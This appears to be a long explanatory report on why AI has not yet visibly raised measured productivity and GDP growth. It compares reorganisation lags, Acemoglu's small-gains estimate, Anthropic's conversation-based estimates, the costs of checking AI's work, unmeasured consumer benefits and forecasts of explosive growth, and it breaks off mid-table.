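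The US economy now produces more than $30 trillion a year, so hidden investment would have to rise by over $300 billion to hide one percentage point of growth for a year. That is roughly equivalent to 1% of everyone's working time, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Workers could easily spend that long learning to use AI, so a point of growth could plausibly stay hidden for a year or two. To hide a point a year for five years, they would have to spend two hours a week on it by the fifth year. Hidden investment can therefore explain a year or two of disappointing growth much better than a decade of it.

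Measured productivity has not dipped since generative AI arrived. Its growth of a little over 2% a year is compatible with a J-curve if true growth is higher, but is not direct evidence of one.

A further difficulty is that software had apparently not reached the phase in which statistics overstate growth by the end of 2017, decades after firms began buying it. In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that hidden investment connected with computers and software had left US TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure by then. The gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to an earlier draft, so it widened by about 0.3 points a year in between. The lag may be that long. But the method infers hidden assets from stock prices, and a company can also be worth more than its recorded assets because it has little competition.

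### Factories that adopted AI early

The most detailed test on AI comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey factories about uses such as machine vision and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Their data come from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI.

Factories that used AI more intensively were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for management practices, equipment and other software. When the researchers followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a loss of about 2%.

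They also tried to isolate cause and effect by using plant managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise had held them back. Expertise makes a plant more likely to adopt AI but, they argue, does not otherwise affect its productivity. This method gives a productivity loss of about 44%. The estimate applies only to the roughly 3% of plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, and the authors warn against treating it as typical. The figure is hard to believe even for those plants, since it implies losing about $11 million a year, as much as the average plant's profit.

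Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 then grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and labor productivity through 2021. This is the upward part of the J-curve, but the comparison includes only firms that survived, and some firms for which AI went badly may have closed.

The study also found that, in the meantime, factories that adopted AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with workers on the factory floor. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the losses were mostly real disruption, whereas the firm in the example above only appeared to lose anything. Either way, the national effect must have been small, because *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026)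 reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

Evidence on generative AI is thinner. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports a J-curve among US banks, whose return on assets relative to other banks rose from about −0.1% to +0.3% in the quarter when they first mentioned generative AI in their filings. A reorganisation is unlikely to pay off in the same quarter a bank announces it, and banks may prefer to talk about AI when business is going well. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve because companies have adopted the tools faster than the methods for specifying and checking what the tools produce. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not test whether the J-curve holds.

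### Why adjacent steps matter

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why adding AI to one step at a time achieves so little. In its model, a piece of work is a sequence of steps, and a worker can do each one by hand or give it to AI and check the result, trying again until it is right. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last result, which saves time, but the whole chain fails if AI gets any step wrong.

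In an example with four steps, two are easy for AI and two are hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand. Each AI attempt takes 6 minutes to prompt and check and succeeds 70% of the time, so using AI takes 8.6 minutes on average, slightly longer than working by hand. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and nearly 12 with AI.

| Order of the steps | Fastest arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|---|
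| Easy, hard, easy, hard | Everything by hand | 28 minutes |
| Easy, easy, hard, hard | AI does both easy steps, with one check | 24.2 minutes |

The steps and the AI are the same in both cases, but AI saves time only when the easy steps are next to each other. Those two steps then take a total of 12.2 minutes instead of 16.

AI may even take over a step that people do better. In another example with three steps, a worker does the middle one faster than AI, but giving all three to AI cuts the total time from 35.4 to 15.6, because the worker no longer has to do the slow first step or check the output between steps. Although AI gets all three steps right only about one time in four, it is still worth retrying when it fails.

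This also means that steady improvements in AI can have sudden effects. In a two-step example, a company uses no AI until AI is 50% reliable on the easy step. Between 50% and about 92%, AI does only that step, and the total time falls from 14 to 10.3. Above 92%, it is worth chaining both steps, and the time falls to 4 as AI approaches perfect reliability, so the last 8 points of reliability save more time than the previous 42.

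Demirer and colleagues say the pattern resembles the productivity J-curve, but their model has no initial decline. It explains a slow start followed by an acceleration, which Rothschild and colleagues call a "hockey-stick" shape. It covers only what AI does within existing jobs. Over a longer period, firms can redesign the jobs, weighing the higher pay of people with broad skills against the time lost when work passes from one person to another.

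Data on how people use Anthropic's models fit the idea. AI does blocks of consecutive steps more often than chance would predict, and of two similar steps, AI is more likely to do the one whose neighbouring steps it also does. Workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI use it less when those steps are scattered. For many occupations the researchers had to ask a language model for the order of tasks, but they found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented. These results support the explanation of where firms use AI, but they don't measure how much firms gain from it.

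### Reorganisation or bottlenecks

The reorganisation and bottleneck views overlap, because a hard step that interrupts a chain is also a weak link. They differ most clearly over what would happen if AI stopped improving tomorrow. In Jones and Tonetti's model, most long-run growth comes from machines taking over new tasks, so growth would eventually slow sharply. If firms mainly need to reorganise, productivity should keep rising for years as they learn to use the AI they already have.

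The reorganisation view predicts that when two firms have the same AI and do the same kind of work, the one that redesigns its processes will gain more, and its advantage will grow over time. The bottleneck view does not by itself imply this.

The best test so far is an experiment by Kim and others, which Demirer and colleagues cite. All the startups had the same AI tools and training, and the researchers varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. Demirer and colleagues read the results as evidence that AI raises productivity mainly when firms change how they work. The smaller losses at young factories are consistent with this, since young factories have fewer routines to disrupt. But startups are unusually easy to reorganise, and none of this evidence measures how much a whole economy would gain.

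### How long the lag can last

About 35 years passed between the first factory use of electric motors and the surge of the 1920s, and computers took nearly 30 years, counting from the start of the era in which Solow was writing. Generative AI has been in wide use for four years. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist, told Yicai that major technologies usually take more than ten years to affect the economy substantially and show almost no effect in the first five, though many people expect generative AI to be faster. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for or against the reorganisation view.

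A weakness of this view is that its supporters can excuse any disappointing year by saying it is too early. Their precedents are also a biased sample. Economists remember electricity and computers because they eventually raised productivity, and would not cite a technology that never did.

Evidence from individual firms could settle the question sooner than national statistics. In manufacturing, early adopters were growing faster within about four years. If companies that adopted generative AI in 2023 and redesigned their work around it have no advantage over similar companies by about 2028, that will be strong evidence against the claim. If such companies do well but national productivity has still not accelerated by the mid-2030s, the more likely explanation is that too few firms can reorganise or that bottlenecks remain when they do. If Brynjolfsson is right that the rise had begun by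 2025, the lag was much shorter than in either precedent.

There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay with AI than with electricity. AI runs on computers that firms already own, so they don't have to wait for old factories to wear out. Unlike an electric motor, it can also do some of the reorganising, for example by documenting how a process works, writing the software that connects two systems or teaching staff.

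Liability and weak incentives can also hold back reorganisation, and these obstacles have little to do with how much work the redesign takes. Rothschild and colleagues point out that companies will not let AI act on its own until it is clear who is responsible for its mistakes. They add that established firms can afford to rebuild but have little reason to disrupt themselves, while new firms have the reason but less money. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Yicai that the managers who would have to approve the changes often have a personal stake in the old arrangement. If established firms hold back for these reasons, the gains may not come until newer competitors replace them, and better AI would only partly speed that up.

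Faster reorganisation would also weaken one explanation for today's growth figures. If AI lets the firm in the example use one worker instead of five to redesign its processes, measured output falls by 1% rather than 5%, so hidden investment explains much less of the missing growth. Anyone who expects a short lag should therefore expect to see the gains soon.

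## The view that AI's productivity gains are small

Economists who blame slow reorganisation still expect large gains eventually. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, doubts that the gains will be large even after firms have had ten years to adapt. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by about 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Nobody could see an effect that small in figures that the government sometimes revises by more than a percentage point.

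### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the amount it saves there, which is Hulten's theorem applied to tasks rather than sectors. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write his calculation as a product of four numbers:

exposed tasks × share worth automating × labor saving × labor's share of cost

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

Of every $1,000 of GDP, $199 comes from tasks that AI could do or help people do much faster. AI is worth using only where it costs less than the time it saves, which Acemoglu expects to be true of 23% of these tasks within ten years. That leaves $46, which is the source of his often-quoted estimate that AI will take over about 5% of tasks. Labor makes up 57% of the cost of those tasks, or $26, and AI saves 27% of that, about $7.

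GDP rises by more than TFP because firms that become more productive also buy more equipment. In a June 2026 interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu put the total gain in GDP at 1% to 1.5% and the TFP gain at 0.55% over the decade. He still expected AI to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably. The TFP figure is lower than 0.7% because it allows for hard tasks, which depend on context and judgment. Acemoglu thinks AI will save less on these than on the easy, well-defined work that most experiments test.

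He also argues that automation can be widespread and still add little to productivity. If an AI system costs only slightly less than a worker, or if connecting it to a firm's other software uses up the savings, the firm may replace the worker but will produce little more for the same spending.

### The same formula with other inputs

Acemoglu took his inputs from studies from 2023 and early 2024. Simon Bunel and Aghion, who also worked on the automation model with Benjamin and Charles Jones, used the same formula but took their inputs from different studies.

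| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |

Changing any one input leaves the gain at about 2% or less. But the inputs are multiplied together, so changing all three raises the gain almost tenfold, to 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest values that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible and 1.24 with the highest. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* also attributes the gap between the two forecasts to the assumptions about inputs.

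Newer evidence has undermined Acemoglu's figure for the share worth automating, 23%, more than any other number in his estimate. The figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, at the computing costs of the time. Aghion and Bunel note that if computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, the same study implies about 50% after ten years, and if they halve every year, about 80%. Companies have also found many more uses for language models since 2024. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the business version of ChatGPT produced seven times as much text in March 2026 as in June 2025, and about four times as much among firms that already had it. These firms used it for writing, data analysis, legal work, finance and much else. But they are unusually large and research-intensive, and Carollo and colleagues find that most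 American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Exposure is harder to judge because researchers define it differently. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from a study of individual tasks, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, so it may include work that AI can't do. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which also uses Acemoglu's framework, counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

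The evidence on labor savings has changed least. Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain in professional writing and a 14% gain in customer service to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure for customer service and added a study in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. Imas reviews later experiments, including one at Google that found a 21% saving in programmers' time and another in which developers completed 26% more code changes. Both results are close to Acemoglu's 27%. However, those experiments tested tools much weaker than today's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

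Acemoglu said in a *Washington Post* interview quoted by MIT News that progress had accelerated around the end of 2025 and that agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks, so the 23% figure now looks too low. But replacing it with 50% only raises his forecast to 1.5% over ten years. Anyone who expects a large effect also has to argue that AI can help with far more tasks or save far more on each.

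The growth figures so far fit Acemoglu's forecast reasonably well. If his 1% to 1.5% gain in GDP came evenly from 2024, GDP would be about 0.3% higher by late 2026. Furman's estimate, half a point since 2019, is slightly higher but very uncertain. Aghion and Bunel's figure would imply a gain of about 1.7% by now if it also came evenly. That is hard to reconcile with the weak TFP data, though they expect a lag like the one after electrification.

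### Forecasts between the two

Aghion and Bunel also make a second estimate from history. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–1932, when factories were electrifying. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom. If AI matches electrification, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year for a while, and if it matches computers, it will add 0.8. These comparisons are a useful guide to how much a major technology can add, but they assume that AI is one, which Acemoglu doubts.

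*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), combines similar inputs with likely adoption rates and the links between industries. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth.

Christopher Pissarides, another Nobel laureate, is closer to Acemoglu. According to the Thai business outlet bangkokbiznews (2026), he argues that AI leaves about 40% of British and American jobs untouched, including nursing and hospitality, so industries such as finance would need enormous gains to compensate. If so, AI affects the other 60%, the share that Aghion and Bunel start from. If those jobs produce 60% of output, their productivity would have to grow about 1.3 points a year faster for AI to add 0.8 points to overall growth, as computers did. That would be a large gain, but hardly an enormous one.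 Pissarides's conclusion therefore depends on the gains within affected jobs being small, and the number of untouched jobs doesn't measure those gains.

### Estimates from conversations with Claude

Acemoglu had to predict which tasks people would use AI for, but AI companies can now observe this directly. In November 2025, Anthropic analysed 100,000 conversations with Claude and asked Claude to estimate how long each piece of work would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI cut this by about 80%. The researchers matched the conversations to a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, weighted each task by its share of the country's wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear.

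Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy came to use AI in this way over ten years, labor productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster and TFP about 1.1 points faster. Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in a high number, but it presents this as an illustration of what current use implies, not a forecast.

Its estimate for labor productivity is about 14 times what Acemoglu's inputs imply, mostly because its saving on each task is larger. The calculation uses logarithms, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as a gain of 1.61, while Acemoglu's 27% saving counts as 0.27. With a gain of 1.61 per task, a total gain of about 18% over the decade requires AI to speed up only about 11% of paid work, compared with the roughly 5% that Acemoglu expects.

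The 80% saving is almost certainly too high. Claude had no record of the time people spent checking and correcting its work after the conversation ended. When the researchers tested Claude on software jobs with recorded times, its time estimates were only slightly less accurate than the developers' own, but tended to be too long. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the saving may not apply to every instance of a task.

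In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and a million records from its API, the service through which businesses build Claude into their own software. It then adjusted for tasks that Claude fails. By its own assessment, Claude succeeded in about two thirds of ordinary conversations. For API users, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that take five hours or more.

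| Added to annual labor productivity growth | Conversations | API |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Treating the tasks in a job as complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Both | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

Anthropic accounts for failure by multiplying the gain on each task by its success rate, which is generous. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with AI, and the AI succeeds two times in three. Someone who must redo the task by hand after each failure spends 32 minutes on average: 12 on the AI attempt, plus 60 more one time in three. Anthropic's method implies only about 20. If every failure worked this way, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7, even before any adjustment for complements. Anthropic's method is more reasonable if people know in advance which parts of a task AI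 can handle and do the rest themselves.

The estimate counts only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, a cutoff that Anthropic chose because it reproduced the earlier result. Lowering the cutoff to 15 raises the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. These numbers are therefore better for comparing the effects of failure and complementarity than for predicting growth.

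### Frey's verification tax

In his May 2026 essay for Social Europe, Frey argues that checking AI's work will take up much of the time that AI saves. He thinks the world would be lucky if AI matched even the short productivity boom that computers brought.

Computers mainly sped up calculation and access to information. A document found online was the same as the library's copy, and a spreadsheet did the arithmetic correctly even if someone entered a wrong number. AI produces the writing, analysis or code itself, and its mistakes can look plausible. Whoever is responsible for the result has to check it, which takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent checking.

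One of his examples is an emergency motion filed by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in which the opposing lawyers found invented citations. He expects agents to make the problem worse, because an agent that moves money or deletes a database can do more damage than a chatbot that writes a bad paragraph. Firms may also hire fewer junior staff and so train fewer of the experts they will later need to check AI's work.

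Frey's most striking evidence is a randomized trial in which AI made experienced software developers 19% slower. The trial had only 16 developers, who worked on code they knew well, and their tasks averaged about two hours. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

Suppose a task would take a programmer eight hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking each attempt means running tests and reading the results, and takes an hour, the programmer spends two hours on average to get a working version and saves six. If checking means reconstructing the agent's reasoning, and takes four hours, the average rises to eight hours and the programmer saves no time. Longer tasks therefore weaken Frey's argument wherever people can check work much faster than they can do it.

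Software often meets this condition because programmers can run automated tests, although tests miss some errors. Mathematics can meet it even better, as the quick checking of the Riemann proof showed. Frey says that AI is useful where errors do little harm and results are easy to test, so his argument implies rapid progress in coding and mathematics. The success of coding agents does not show that AI will save as much time in law, medicine or public policy, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

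When Frey contrasts AI with computers, he leaves out that firms already check people's work. A senior lawyer reviews a junior colleague's draft before it goes to court. If AI writes a draft of similar quality, the firm saves the junior's time and review takes no longer than before. The verification tax adds work only if AI's drafts need more checking than a person's, or if AI produces more drafts than reviewers can check.

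### How this differs from the bottleneck view

Acemoglu expects small gains because he thinks AI will be worth using on few tasks and will save a modest amount on each. Doubling the savings per task would double his forecast. If AI did all the labor in those tasks at no cost, total factor productivity would rise 2.6% instead of 0.7%. It would rise 11% if AI did the same for every task exposed to it.

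Jones and Tonetti calculate a gain of 19% if AI does all mental work for free and nobody moves to other tasks, so their result does not depend on AI being weak.

Someone can hold either the bottleneck view or the view that AI's productivity gains are small without holding the other. Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun, but they don't expect double-digit growth soon. Acemoglu's pessimism depends much more on what the technology can do. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubts is near. If AI became cheap and reliable at most mental work, his main reason for expecting small gains would disappear, but Jones and Tonetti's bottlenecks would remain.

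Verification mostly limits AI's productivity gains by reducing the time saved on each task, although Frey calls it a bottleneck. If a 60-minute task needs 40 minutes of checking when AI drafts it, even an instant draft saves only 20 minutes. Better AI could reduce the time people spend checking, either by making fewer mistakes or by doing some of the checking itself.

The two discounts can also apply together. Acemoglu's formula leaves out complementarity between tasks. This omission matters little when savings are small, but when they are as large as 80%, treating tasks as complements cuts Anthropic's estimate by half or more.

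### New products and faster research

Acemoglu's formula and Jones and Tonetti's calculation for software and mental work both start from a fixed list of tasks that people already do. Something that nobody sells yet has no share of GDP, so neither calculation counts it, however valuable it becomes. Acemoglu would like to see AI that lets workers offer new services, which he considers the most promising way for it to raise productivity. He gives the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news instead of helping newspapers produce the same articles faster.

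The estimates also omit faster research, although Jones and Tonetti include it in their simulations of the future. Aghion and Bunel therefore say their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound. They argue that cheaper production raises growth only until the whole economy has adopted AI, while a lasting increase in the flow of ideas could raise growth permanently. They acknowledge that the size and timing of this effect are very uncertain.

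*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes innovation in a model of the US economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, so including innovation does not by itself produce fast growth. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows 15% a year. Over so short a period, growth depends more on how quickly AI takes over cognitive work than on new discoveries.

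## The view that GDP misses much of what AI provides

Acemoglu's formula leaves out products that nobody sells yet. GDP also leaves out many products people already use, because they are free. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and others have estimated that chatbots already give Americans benefits worth well over $100 billion a year beyond what they pay for them. Brynjolfsson also thinks AI is raising measured productivity.

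### Free services and unpaid work at home

GDP includes a household's chatbot subscription but not its free use of a chatbot. The chatbot company may rent computing power to answer free users, but that payment is revenue for the cloud company and a cost for the chatbot company, so the two cancel out. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so around 4% were paying.

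| What AI provides | Immediate effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| A household's paid subscription | Rises by the price |
| Free chatbot use at home | None |
| Free advice that replaces a paid service | Falls by the price of the service |
| Better answers for the same subscription price | Rises only if statisticians adjust the price for quality |
| More cars from the same factory | Rises by the value of the extra cars |
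| Know-how that a firm builds up while it reorganises | Mostly none until the firm produces more |

AI can therefore lower GDP while making people better off. Suppose a tenant used to pay a lawyer $300 to check a lease and now gets equally good advice from a free chatbot. GDP falls by $300. It recovers once the tenant spends the money on something else and the lawyer finds other work, but it still doesn't count the free advice, which the tenant now has in addition to the other purchase. Coyle and Poquiz expect the same effect when chatbots advise patients on whether they need a doctor.

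GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, such as comparing insurance policies or looking for a job. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied ChatGPT's effect on this work using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. To isolate that effect, the paper used the websites each household visited in 2021 to predict how useful that household would find ChatGPT.

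Adopting ChatGPT led households to spend far more time on leisure sites but no more time on productive tasks. People who spend more time online normally do more of both, so the researchers infer that adopters were finishing productive tasks faster. Using a model, they estimate the gain in efficiency at 76% to 176%.

That range depends heavily on the model, because the data do not show what the households accomplished. The data also exclude phones, and the estimated rise in leisure browsing, more than fourfold, is hard to believe as a typical effect. (People may also take time that AI saves at work as leisure, one of the benefits that *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) considers.)

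### What people would accept to go without AI

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. This surplus is hard to observe for free services. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis therefore explored asking large numbers of people online how much money they would accept to give up such a service.

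Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied this method to AI. They asked each user whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user.

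| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The latest update to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the total value of generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The number of users grew between March and July, but the average value per user fell slightly.

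The total depends heavily on a minority of users. In March, 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. If every user valued AI at the median, the March total would have been only about $16 billion. The true total could be higher, since some of those who refused $500 might have refused $1,000 too. It could also be much lower, because the offer was hypothetical and people may not know how they would react to a real one. Almost half of the users said they used AI for work, so the total may include some benefits that GDP already counts as higher output.

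The $183 billion is about 0.6% of US GDP. But that is the benefit in a single year, and growth measures how much output changes from one year to the next. If the benefit is still $183 billion a year from now, it will have added nothing to that year's growth. The benefit rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, so including it in GDP would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Since ChatGPT's release, the addition would have averaged about 0.16 points a year. Furman's estimate implies that AI contributed roughly the same amount to measured productivity over that period, so including the benefit would about double AI's total effect, which would still be small.

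### Adjusting prices for quality

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index misses a fall in prices, they miss growth in output. For a product that doesn't change, they can compare its price in two periods. When a product improves, they may use hedonic methods, which estimate how much each feature is worth to buyers. Suppose a manufacturer brings out a faster laptop at the same $1,000 price as the old one, and buyers typically pay $200 for that much extra speed. The price of a laptop of the old quality has in effect fallen to $800, so $1,000 of spending now counts as 25% more output.

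Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that hedonic methods work poorly for AI because models often improve in jumps and lack a stable list of features to price. They instead divided the launch prices of leading models by the models' scores on a capability index. The adjusted price fell 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, compared with 24.5% without the adjustment. These rates are uncertain because they come from only 19 model releases.

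Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tracked the cheapest model available at each level of performance and found a much steeper decline in price. The price per token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word, fell around 97% a year. Newer models write longer answers, and adjusting for this reduces the decline to 94%. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much AI each year as the year before, compared with 1.6 times as much on the estimate by Bontadini and colleagues.

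The two studies measure different things. A firm that is content with last year's capabilities can switch to a far cheaper model, while a firm that always buys the best model gets better ones over time but sees the price fall more slowly. Neither study shows what the improvement is worth to users. For example, a person gains nothing from a higher test score if last year's model already answered their simple questions correctly.

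Even a large error in measuring AI prices may have little effect on total GDP, because most of the AI that businesses buy counts as an input. If statisticians underestimate how much AI a carmaker got for its money, they credit too much of the productivity gain to the carmaker and too little to the AI company, but they still count the right number of cars. These errors affect GDP directly when households buy the AI or when firms record it as an investment.

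Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvements in AI had passed straight into final products, they would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound. The actual contribution is probably far lower, because a law firm that gets 16 times as much AI for the same money does not give its clients 16 times as much legal advice.

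### What statistical agencies are changing

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, makes AI a distinct type of software and counts data as an asset. It also clarifies that a firm with a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware should record an investment if it bears the risk of operating the hardware. A software licence of a year or more counts as an asset even if the software runs in the cloud. But Bontadini and colleagues point out that firms mostly pay for AI by usage, and these payments still count as running costs. Most of the know-how firms develop when they reorganise around AI also remains outside the official figures.

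The US accounts had no separate line for AI in February 2026, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). In April, *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) discussed which industries to include in a satellite account, and pointed to chipmaking, software and computer services. A satellite account supplements official GDP without changing it. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), also from April, called for data on each industry's AI spending and for price indexes that hold quality constant.

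The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, plans to publish experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy in 2026. (It now calls this the "super intelligence" economy because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch.) A proposal from Brookings, a Washington think tank, would also track how AI affects how households use their time.

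### Whether the gap has grown

Official statistics missed some of the benefits of new technology long before AI. Mismeasurement can therefore explain why growth has not accelerated only if the statistics now understate growth by more each year than they used to. If they have always understated it by half a percentage point a year, correcting the error would raise the earlier and recent figures equally and reveal no acceleration.

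Economists had a similar debate after 2004, when US productivity growth slowed just as free services such as social media were spreading. Korinek and McKelvey summarise two studies of whether uncounted benefits could explain the slowdown, by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf in 2016 and by Syverson in 2017. Both found real measurement errors, but ones too small to explain the slowdown. If digital services had been hiding growth, productivity growth should also have slowed most in the countries where people used them most, but it did not.

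In slides for a talk, Collis reports that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2004 and 2017, when productivity growth had fallen by more than a point. Counting improvements in smartphones, such as better cameras, would have added 0.63 points, about half of the slowdown. But unmeasured gains help explain the slowdown only if they were smaller before 2004, and they were already large then. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by the economist Jerry Hausman, which found that the US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 points a year because it left out mobile phones.

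These figures weaken the case that uncounted benefits are hiding an AI boom. By the Stanford estimates, including the consumer benefits of generative AI would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the past year, a third of what Collis reports for smartphones. If smartphones are now improving more slowly, the statistics may be missing less growth than they did ten years ago. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out unmeasured benefits to firms and the estimates for smartphones and AI may not be fully comparable.

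Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey expect errors in measuring AI to become a bigger problem, though they do not claim that these errors change the headline figures much today. People had to spend time using smartphones and free websites to benefit from them, which limited how much the statistics could miss. If AI can replace human labor, that limit will weaken. But people would pay for much of what AI then produced, and GDP counts paid goods and services.

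### Which needs AI meets

Diane Coyle, the Cambridge economist who wrote *Making AI Count* with Poquiz, thinks research on AI and growth focuses too much on what the technology can produce and too little on what people will want it for. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she argues that growth comes from solving problems people still have, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has made the solution cheap.

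One of Coyle's examples is light. In the mid-19th century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century, it took less than half a second of work. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2% of Britain's GDP and printing 0.5%, though a modern economy could not do without either. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way, as Baumol's argument also implies, and value to shift toward human relationships, trust and handmade goods. AI could still raise growth by speeding up discoveries in medicine, materials or energy, but the size of the gain would depend on how highly people value the results.

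Coyle's examples are of technologies that finished spreading long ago, so they are weaker evidence about the years when a technology is still transforming other industries. Electricity generation is a small industry today, but the switch to electric motors helped cause the surge in US manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

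## The view that bottlenecks will give way and growth will accelerate sharply

Electric motors and computers took over many tasks but left people to do the rest. Many AI researchers, and some economists, expect AI to eventually do essentially every task, including the research that improves AI. Labor would then stop being scarce, and they think growth could exceed 10% a year.

Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas, who disagree with him, collect several bolder forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, though an economy that doubled twice in ten years would need to grow only about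 15% a year.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, make the economic case in detail in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They call growth explosive when world output is at least 30% higher than in any earlier year. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses a similar threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

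### Why machine workers remove diminishing returns

In a standard textbook model, output depends on capital *K*, labor *L* and technology *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to capital and to workers. Suppose all three start at 1 and the economy keeps doubling its capital.

| Capital | Output with a fixed number of workers | Output if machine workers double too |
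|---|---|---|
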